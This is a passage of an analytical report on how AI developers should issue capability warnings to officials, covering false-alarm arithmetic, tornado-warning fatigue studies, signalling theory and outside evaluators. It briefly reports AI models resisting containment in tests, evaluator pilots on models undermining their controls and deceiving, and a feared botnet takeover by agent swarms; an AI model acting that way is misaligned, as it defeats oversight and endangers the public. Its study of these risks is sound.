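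Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. A developer that runs ten independent tests, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, will get at least one positive result for 65% of harmless models (1 − 0.9^10). It should therefore set its threshold for the whole group of tests and report the negative results along with the positive ones. An official who hears only about the positive test will overestimate the danger, even if the developer describes that test accurately.

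Developers can estimate a test's false-alarm rate by running it on older models known to lack the ability. The hit rate is harder to estimate because few models, if any, have a new ability.

### Graded warnings

How confident a developer should be before it warns depends on the possible response, because some responses are far more burdensome than others. The table gives invented figures for three responses.

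| Response | Cost | Loss it would avoid | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a government testing centre and share the results | $0.2 million | $20 million | 1% |
| Government testers examine the model, and operators of critical systems prepare to patch | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Delay the release and start emergency patching | $300 million | $500 million | 60% |

In the example with a 5% base rate, the least burdensome response is worthwhile before anyone runs a test, which is an argument for routine contact about every frontier model. One positive result raises the probability to 32%, enough to justify outside testing, and two independent positives raise it to 81%, enough to justify the emergency measures. If the two tests overlap and the probability is only 45%, the developer should look for a better test before asking for a delay.

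A developer can reasonably tell a specialist office about a jump that it thinks is unlikely, as long as it gives the probability. It should usually think the jump is more likely than not before it asks for expensive emergency measures, but a lower probability can be enough if the possible loss is very large. If the measures would avoid a $5 billion loss instead of a $500 million one, the probability needed to justify them falls from 60% to 6%. Estimates of the harm from a new AI ability can easily differ by a factor of ten, so people who agree about the test results may still disagree strongly about what to do.

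### Warning now or waiting for another test

The cost-loss rule treats the decision as a single moment, but a developer can often wait a few days for another result. David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell modelled this choice for an intelligence analyst in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*. In each period, the analyst goes through four steps:

1. Use new signals to update the probability of each possible state of the crisis, allowing for unreliable sources and for signals that come from the same source.
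2. Project forward to estimate the chance that the crisis arrives in each later period.
3. For every type of alert and every possible time of issuing it, add the cost of the alert to the expected loss from a crisis that arrives before the response is ready.
4. If the lowest total belongs to an alert now, issue it. Otherwise wait for the next signal and start again.

An analyst who waits gains information and postpones the burden of responding, but waiting too long leaves no time to respond. Every crisis in the model eventually arrives, so "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". A similar assumption seems reasonable for many AI abilities. If AI models keep improving, a warning about a particular ability will often prove early rather than wrong, though it can still waste money and attention.

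Blum and Paté-Cornell tried the model on the ten days before Pearl Harbor. The Japanese carriers had gone silent after November 26, 1941, and both Kimmel and naval intelligence took this to mean that they were in home waters. In the model, silence is equally likely whether the carriers are in home waters or crossing the open Pacific, and less likely if they are near most of their possible targets. Each silent half-day therefore makes a distant target such as Hawaii a little more probable.

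The probability of an attack on Hawaii stayed low. The starting estimates were 85.5% for Manila Bay in the Philippines and 9.5% for Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies. Even on December 6, the model's estimate for an attack on Oahu within a week was only about 2.5%. Yet the best time for an alert was December 2, five days before the attack, because the modellers had assumed that the loss from a successful attack would be 100,000 times the loss from an alert.

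This result depends heavily on that assumption. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American leaders had weighed these costs, and they describe their figures as illustrative. By the simple cost-loss rule, a ratio of 100,000 to one would justify up to 100,000 needless alerts for each real attack, and no navy could work that way. The model also gives every alert a fixed cost, whether true or false, so it leaves out any loss of trust after a false alarm. The example required about 14,000 probability estimates, most of them generated by simple rules. The model cannot correct a bad starting estimate or produce an alert about a crisis nobody has imagined.

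Even without the numbers, the same logic applies. Waiting makes sense only if the next result could change the decision and will arrive while there is still time to respond. If the danger is months away, a developer that can repeat a suspicious test in three days should normally do so before asking for emergency measures. It should not wait if it would ask for the same measures whatever the result, or if the model is due for release the next morning.

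### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

False alarms have a direct cost even if nobody loses trust. Sutter and Erickson (2010), in *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. The Weather Service warned whole counties until October 2007, when it began to warn only the area in a storm's path. This reduces the cost of a warning whether or not it is right.

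Warning fatigue is harder to measure. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to compare tornadoes in parts of the United States with different shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. However, casualty records don't show whether people had ignored a warning.

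Surveys have looked at behaviour more directly, with conflicting results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. The estimate implies that the odds of acting were about 18% lower where the false-alarm share was ten percentage points higher. The researchers urged significant caution about the result.

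Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. In the first two surveys, people in counties with a false-alarm share ten percentage points higher had about 6% *higher* odds of acting on a warning. The published significance level implies a margin of error from roughly 3% lower to 15% higher, which excludes the 18% drop that Trainor and colleagues found. A small sample therefore can't explain the disagreement between the studies. They covered different regions, and Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of earlier tornadoes, which may explain part of it.

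Both surveys also suggest that people don't keep count of false alarms. In most of the places that Trainor and colleagues studied, more than half of warnings were false, but 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two out of ten. Respondents in the south-east estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false, while the true figure for their counties was close to 90%. If people don't know how often their local warnings are false, some other difference between counties may explain why they respond less in some places.

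People's beliefs about a warning system's accuracy may matter more than its actual accuracy. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found in a large regional survey that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Both misses and false alarms damaged the system's credibility, so a sender can't protect its reputation just by staying quiet.

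Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers control the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer aid advised them, and it gave some groups more false alarms than others. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. When the advice included the probability of frost, people followed it more often and made better decisions.

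In an earlier version of the task, described by LeClerc (2014) in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, an aid recommended salting whenever the chance of frost was above about 17%, which was the right threshold for the costs in the game. It recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, and 25 of those were false alarms. Participants stopped following this good advice after an average of only three nights.

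*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found a similar pattern with 240 students who played 100 rounds of a game built on the cost-loss rule. In one version, students could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100, and without a forecast most of them took the risk. When paying was the better choice, students paid 88% of the time if they saw the probability of a loss, but only 62% of the time if they saw just a recommendation. Each wrong forecast made students less likely to follow later advice to depart from the usual choice. The odds fell by about 5% when they saw probabilities and by about 9% when they saw only recommendations. Explaining how the experimenters had worked out the recommendations made little difference.

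Hospital software that checks prescriptions warns doctors about possible drug interactions, allergies and wrong doses. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were probably correct, because the software often flags combinations that a doctor has chosen on purpose. But a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may dismiss an important one too.

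The US colour-coded terrorism alert failed in a different way. From 2002 the Department of Homeland Security ranked the threat in five colours, from green to red, but the level never fell below yellow, the middle one. People couldn't tell from the colour alone what the threat was or what they should do differently. In 2011 the department replaced the system with alerts that describe a threat and expire on a set date. The failure shows that graded levels are useful only if each one leads to a different action and the sender is willing to lower them. It is weak evidence about the effect of false alarms, because people had nothing to respond to in a warning that never ended.

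These studies suggest that some warning fatigue is likely, but its size is very uncertain. They don't support the idea that one or two false alarms ruin a sender's credibility. The experiments more consistently show that people tolerate false alarms better when they see a probability, though the stakes were modest and the participants were mostly students.

### How far this applies to officials

Unlike residents in a tornado's path, officials who receive capability warnings have staff, can question the sender, and can often have someone check the evidence. They also hear from only a few frontier developers, so they are more likely to remember each warning and who sent it. Fatigue from too many warnings, as with the drug alerts, should be less of a problem, but a single conspicuous mistake could do more damage.

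Officials also answer publicly for the consequences. One who ignores a correct warning may lose their career, which is a reason to take warnings seriously. But one who supports an expensive response to a false alarm may face ridicule or lose influence, as Israel's David Elazar may have done after May 1973.

Participants in the weather experiments learnt the result every round, but officials may never learn whether a capability warning was right, particularly if a company adds safeguards or withholds the model. They will then judge the sender by its reputation or by whether a disaster followed, so they could easily count a sound warning as a false alarm.

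For these reasons it would be a mistake to apply the tornado percentages to governments. However, when Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. Officials are likely to draw the same distinction, and a developer can help them by explaining afterwards what it knew and why it warned. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) similarly says that openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism.

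### The record of AI warnings

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages, and two outside researchers published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

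The warning looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's caution probably did not avert the harm, because the outside copy was available for more than two months without any reported wave of abuse, although few people may have used it. The strategic warning was early rather than wrong, since later models do make convincing spam and propaganda cheap to produce. The false alarm did relatively little damage because OpenAI addressed the public and asked no government for emergency action.

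In 2025, two developers added biological safeguards without being sure their models needed them. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make biological weapons. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but could no longer rule it out. In July, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

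Neither company claimed that a dangerous jump had happened, so their statements will still have been accurate if later tests show that these models couldn't have helped a novice much. Such precautions should be judged by the cost-loss rule. Extra filters use computing time and block some harmless questions from biologists, but a successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people, so even a small probability of one could justify the filters. These cases shouldn't count as hits either, because adding safeguards doesn't prove that the danger is real.

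Warnings about hacking have a better record so far. In December 2025 OpenAI said its coming models might reach the "high" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. GPT-5.5's results on AISI's cyber range the following April fit the warning, though AISI's test and OpenAI's threshold are different. Outside tests also confirmed the central part of Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, that the model could build working attacks.

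Developers have clearly failed to warn at least once. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI got a warning, even though its staff had seen signs of trouble. The jailbreak that Amazon reported in June is harder to classify, because it was real but, according to Anthropic, gave users nothing they couldn't get from other models.

These cases are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate for AI companies, and they are not a fair sample. The public hears about warnings that companies choose to announce and misses that end in an incident, but rarely about a company that suspected a jump, stayed silent and turned out to be right.

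### False alarms, precautions and averted dangers

A false alarm, a sensible precaution and an averted disaster can all look the same afterwards. If a good response would have prevented an attack, the lack of one is weak evidence about whether the warning was right.

A capability warning is a claim about what a model can do, so checking whether the model had the ability is more informative than checking whether anyone misused it. Testers can often settle this even if no misuse ever occurs. If a developer said a model could do something and careful tests show that it couldn't, the warning was a false alarm. If the developer said only that it couldn't rule the ability out, the warning was a precaution and should be judged by whether the evidence available at the time justified the burden it imposed.

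Showing that a warning averted harm means establishing that the ability was real and that the response made the difference. The best evidence comes from places that did not respond. If attackers use a flaw against organisations that did not install a patch but fail against those that did, the patch probably prevented damage. Danger can also pass for reasons unrelated to the response, as it did in May 1973, when Sadat put off his attack at Syria's request.

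Officials can also judge the accuracy of a developer's warnings over time, if each one includes a probability and a date by which tests should settle it. Suppose a company sends five unrelated warnings, each with a 30% chance of being right, and all five are false alarms. This would happen about one time in six even if every estimate was accurate, so officials should not conclude much from it. Ten false alarms in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the estimates were accurate, so officials would then have good reason to give the company's estimates less weight.

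## Why should officials believe a company that may gain from alarm?

A record of accurate warnings takes years to build. Until a company has one, officials will ask what it gains by alarming them. It may gain a good deal, because customers and investors who hear that a model is dangerous also learn that it is powerful. A warning can also lead to rules that hurt the company's rivals.

### The charge of self-interested alarm

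In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to control, and Sacks thought the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. In April 2026 he conceded that the warning about Mythos Preview's hacking skill seemed legitimate. His concession is better evidence than an ally's praise because he had good reason to dismiss the warning. The BBC aired similar suspicions about the companies' motives that month.

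In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that AI companies that believe their own warnings are morally obliged to stop work and try to stop everyone else, and that those that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

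Newport's argument leaves out a third possibility, that a company sincerely expects a worse outcome if it leaves the field to others. He finds that excuse absurd, and perhaps it is. But even if he is right that the companies are hypocrites, their warnings can still be true, just as a safety regulator who read Ford's announcement would still inspect the trucks.

Officials can check a company's lobbying, which is more concrete evidence. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Officials have good reason to doubt a company's sincerity when it calls a danger grave but opposes checks on itself.

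The companies reply that they have made sacrifices for caution. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had kept informing the public about risks even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. In a November 2026 sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards no government had yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly.

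The accusation of regulatory capture also fits some of the rules poorly. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and few start-ups earn that much. Alarm can also hurt the company that raises it, as it did when the government's June restriction took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days.

### Why words alone convey so little

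In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a receiver can learn from a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. They studied cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked.

Suppose the danger from a new model is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the company knows the number. The official wants a response that matches the danger, while the company always wants one 10 points stronger. The official can't believe an exact figure, because the company would add 10 to it. Subtracting 10 wouldn't help, because the company would expect that and add more.

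The company can still convey some information by sending one of two credible messages, "below 30" or "above 30". The official responds at the middle of the range, with 15 or 65. If the danger is exactly 30, the company would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 15 if the danger is lower and 65 if it is higher, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message. If the company wanted only 5 extra points, it could credibly use three grades of warning. If it wanted 25 or more, the official would learn nothing from its warnings.

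The same arithmetic applies to a company that wants a weaker response because it fears restrictions. Officials therefore can't correct for a company's interests simply by discounting every warning. They first need to know whether the company wants a stronger or weaker response, which may differ between a hacking skill it hopes to sell to defenders and an ability that might lead to a ban.

But officials can test the model, so cheap-talk theory fully applies only to the parts of a capability warning they can't check, such as a company's prediction of what its next model will do.

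### When withholding a model is convincing

Expensive actions can be more convincing than words, but only if they are harder for a pretender to take than for someone honest. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can't tell which applicants are able. A degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find education easier and less able people find it too hard to be worth the extra pay.

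Withholding a model can work in the same way. Let *R* be the revenue a company gives up by holding the model back, and *B* what it gains when people believe its alarm. Let *D* be the damage the company itself would suffer, through lawsuits or lost customers, if it released a truly dangerous model. A bluffer with a harmless model pays *R* to get *B*. An honest warner also pays *R* and gets *B*, but avoids *D* as well. Withholding separates them when

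*R* − *D* < *B* < *R*.

Invented figures, in millions of dollars, show how this can fail:

| Situation | *R* | *B* | *D* | Honest warner | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal works | 400 | 200 | 300 | Withholds | Releases |
| The company lacks the computing power to serve many customers | 100 | 200 | 300 | Withholds | Withholds |
| Secrecy brings prestige and investment | 400 | 500 | 300 | Withholds | Withholds |
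| Other people would bear nearly all the harm | 400 | 200 | 50 | Releases | Releases |

The last row suggests an extra benefit of making AI companies liable for the harm they cause. If *D* is close to zero, officials can hardly ever use withholding to tell an honest company from a bluffer. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave existing liability intact. Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

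Withholding a model is weaker evidence of an honest warning than the simple condition implies, because a bluffer's model is probably less capable than an honest warner's and would have earned less. But the evidence gets stronger the longer the company withholds the model, because the lost revenue grows every week while much of the publicity comes with the announcement. Withholding a model for six months is therefore much more convincing than announcing that you will.

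Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is hard to judge by this standard. If Anthropic was short of computing power, the restriction would have cost it little revenue. Anthropic denied having a shortage, but outsiders couldn't easily check. The secrecy also brought enormous attention, and Anthropic gave up general sales only briefly, since it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public about two months later. The restriction was consistent with an honest warning but was weak evidence of one, and AISI's tests gave officials better evidence. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is no evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because the government had asked for it.

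### The delay of November 30

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its latest model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

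Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81 billion. A sceptic could say that the company had profited from caution, though a one-day rise can have several causes. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend. Still, the share price cannot be used as proof that the delay hurt Anthropic.

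Moving staff may be a stronger signal. Nolan reports that Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A company that was bluffing would have reason to avoid this, since those people can't improve its next product while they work on safeguards. Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of another model, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

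Other steps involve less sacrifice. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try waiting only 14 days. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

That last possibility is the hardest for outsiders to rule out. If the chips or data for the new model would not have been ready until January anyway, Anthropic gave up almost nothing by delaying. An outside evaluator with access to the training schedule could settle this, and Anthropic should ask one to. The delay was not itself a capability warning, because Amodei did not say that the model had made a jump. At most, it is evidence of how seriously officials should take the next warning.

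### Evaluators inside the companies

Inviting outsiders to test a model can help officials tell honest companies from bluffers, and it costs a company much less than withholding the model. A test risks exposing a bluffer but does little harm to an honest company. The value of the invitation depends on what the outsiders can see and publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути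 «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (in Ukrainian).

For METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, the company had a broader right to remove any non-public information, and it used that right to remove most of the key evidence. METR could still disclose this and describe the kinds of evidence removed. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement, but they knew how much of the key evidence they couldn't see.

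METR's access did reveal a discrepancy, but Anthropic's public statement was, if anything, too calm. In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the document, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

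Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small, that Anthropic can withdraw its access, and that the two are socially too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and that METR received no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

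These are good objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker ones to treating it as a witness, because a witness doesn't need the power to stop anything. Still, a friendly witness may give a company the benefit of the doubt on close questions, so officials should prefer to hear from at least one evaluator outside that social circle.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's agreements with four organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*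 (2026) also describes a list of pre-approved employees in Apollo Research's pilot. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise. However, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the terms allow Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders can tell a clean result from an incomplete search.

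The larger problem is that the pilots mostly don't examine the capabilities a warning would be about. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Officials could not learn from either pilot whether a new OpenAI model had suddenly improved at hacking or biology.

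Government testers can answer that question more directly. They don't sell models, and they can run the same test on several companies' products, as AISI did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Their main weakness is that, as long as testing is voluntary, a company decides which version to hand over and when. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. If a law required testing, agreeing to it would no longer be a sign of honesty, but officials would need such signs less because they would have the results.

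### Staff who speak out

Employees who contradict their employer have less obvious reasons to exaggerate. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 24, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Several employees feared executives would put profit first.

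OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost.

The article cites two dozen sources, but colleagues can easily share an error. It gives no test scores that an outsider could check, and because the sources are anonymous, readers can't judge their expertise or motives. A headline about models too powerful to release could even serve as the advertising that sceptics complain about. Still, the sources are fairly good evidence that staff inside the companies are really worried and that their worry extends to their own management, which is hard to explain as marketing.

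Named dissenters take a bigger risk. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Giving up a job at a company about to go public is good evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because sincere people are often wrong about the future. An official who hears from such a person should ask which test result worried them most, then try to obtain it.

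### American warnings about Iraq and Ukraine

Governments face the same doubts when they warn each other. On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He cited four sources. The most important was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had told his story to German intelligence officers, some of whom doubted him. US military intelligence had already labelled another of the four a fabricator. Inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons after the invasion, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

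In November 2021 the United States began to warn its allies that Russia might invade Ukraine, and it disclosed far more than usual. In early December the *Washington Post* reported an American assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In the following weeks US officials described alleged Russian plots to stage a pretext for war, including a fake video of an attack with actors playing mourners. When a reporter asked for evidence of the video, the State Department's spokesman could offer only his own statement.

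Poland and the Baltic states largely shared the American and British view, while France and Germany doubted it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was spreading panic and hurting the economy. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when Russia attacked on February 24, and had to leave by road.

The faulty intelligence on Iraq was part of the reason for the doubt. Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged this at the Security Council a week before Russia invaded Ukraine. He said that some people remembered earlier intelligence that had not held up, but that he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. Iraq doesn't explain all of the doubt, though. France's most senior general, Thierry Burkhard, later told *Le Monde* that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. Israel's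 analysts had made a similar mistake about Sadat, and the French might have made theirs even if Powell had been right about Iraq.

Blinken's reply suggests that officials can ask whether a company's warning supports something the company already wanted. In 2003 the US government was arguing for a war it was prepared to fight, but in 2022 it had ruled out sending its own troops to fight in Ukraine and would have looked foolish within weeks if Russia had not invaded. Similarly, a developer is more believable when acting on its warning would restrict its own most profitable model than when it would mainly restrict a competitor's.

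The disclosures also differed in how much outsiders could check. Anyone could buy commercial satellite photographs of the Russian build-up, so few people disputed that the troops were there. They disagreed about what Vladimir Putin meant to do with them, which no photograph could show. AI developers are better placed because outsiders can test a model's abilities, but predictions about who will misuse it are as hard to verify as Putin's intentions were.

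Powell's error still damaged American credibility nineteen years later, under a different president. If officials judge AI companies as a group in the same way, one developer's exaggeration could make them doubt a competitor's honest warning. Even when a warning proves correct, officials have reason to trust its source only on similar judgements. Many US officials who foresaw the invasion also expected Kyiv to fall within days. An official who trusts Anthropic's claims about working exploits because outside tests supported them should not automatically trust its forecasts about the economy.

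### What raises belief most

Independent tests usually provide much stronger evidence than a company's assurances. Suppose a company would announce a jump 90% of the time when it had one, and 60% of the time when it didn't, because alarm is good publicity. Its announcement multiplies the odds of a real jump by only 1.5, so an official who thought a jump was 10% likely should raise that estimate to about 14%. Suppose an independent test catches 90% of real jumps and has a 10% false-alarm rate. If it then gives a positive result, the probability rises to 60%.

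Evidence that others can reproduce is better still, because it requires the least trust. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's access at Anthropic that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a company gives a government laboratory the model, the tasks and the exact settings, and the laboratory gets the same result, the company's motives hardly matter, although the two may still disagree about what the result means. Publishing a dangerous test in full could help attackers, so some of this checking has to stay confidential.

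When nobody can rerun the test, the next best evidence is confirmation from someone who did not rely on the company's account. Powell's four sources show how easily apparent confirmation can fail. An official should ask who chose the second evaluator, and whether it ran its own test or only reviewed the first evaluator's results.

A public record of past predictions takes longer to build, and it helps only if the predictions are precise enough to check. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That period runs from March to September 2027, but if no swarm tries, nobody will be able to tell whether he was right. Officials could score a prediction that named a simulated network, a success rate and a date. The company would also have to publish its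 failed predictions, because a list of successes chosen afterwards proves little.

Separating a warning from a product launch helps less than any of these measures, but it takes little effort. It reduces what a bluffer can gain (*B* in the condition for withholding). Anthropic announced the danger of Mythos Preview together with a programme that gave large companies access to the model, and OpenAI's chief scientist published his fears about the pace of AI in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Both warnings may have been sincere, but officials could not easily tell them from advertising. A developer could brief officials weeks before any launch, through staff with no sales role and without offering them the product. If the launch is only days away, the developer should warn them anyway and say what it expects to earn from the model.

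## What should a warning say?

Even an official who trusts the sender can misread the message. In March 1951 the CIA's Board of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planning head was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds.

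### Kent's odds

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes asking the rest of the board the same question. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Some twenty specialists had worked on the draft and the board had approved it, yet its members had agreed only on the words. A follow-up estimate repeated the phrase.

A gap that wide can change a decision. In the earlier example, which used invented costs for three responses to a possible jump, a 20% chance of a jump justified outside testing but not a delayed release, while an 80% chance justified both.

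Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to them, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 |
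| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 |

The rules reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but had odds nobody could estimate, and they allowed no adjectives with it. Under these rules, Kent would have had to write that an attack was "probable", and the colleague who was thinking of 20% would have had to object.

Two of Kent's smaller points apply directly to AI. First, "could" has two meanings. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean that they have the skill or that there is some chance they will do it. "The model could shut down a hospital network" is ambiguous in the same way, so a developer should state separately what the model can do and how likely anyone is to use it for that. Second, a 30% chance of something grave matters a great deal, but calling it "improbable" makes it sound negligible. Kent's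 solution was to use more words, but giving the number is shorter.

Kent also distinguished three kinds of statement, using a briefing on aerial photographs of an airfield as his example. The length of the runway is a fact. The claim that the airfield is military is a judgement from strong but indirect evidence. The claim that the country will probably lengthen the runway is an estimate of something its leaders may not have decided yet.

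A capability warning usually contains a fact, a judgement and an estimate. For example, a developer might report that a model took over a simulated network in six of ten attempts, judge that it could do the same to a real one, and estimate that a rival will have the ability by autumn. If the developer writes all three in the same confident tone, an official who finds that the estimate was wrong may stop believing the fact.

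### Words and numbers in experiments

Kent's evidence came from one board and one phrase. In an experiment that Heuer describes in his book on intelligence analysis, 23 NATO officers read sentences that differed only in their expression of probability and gave a percentage for each. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other expressions.

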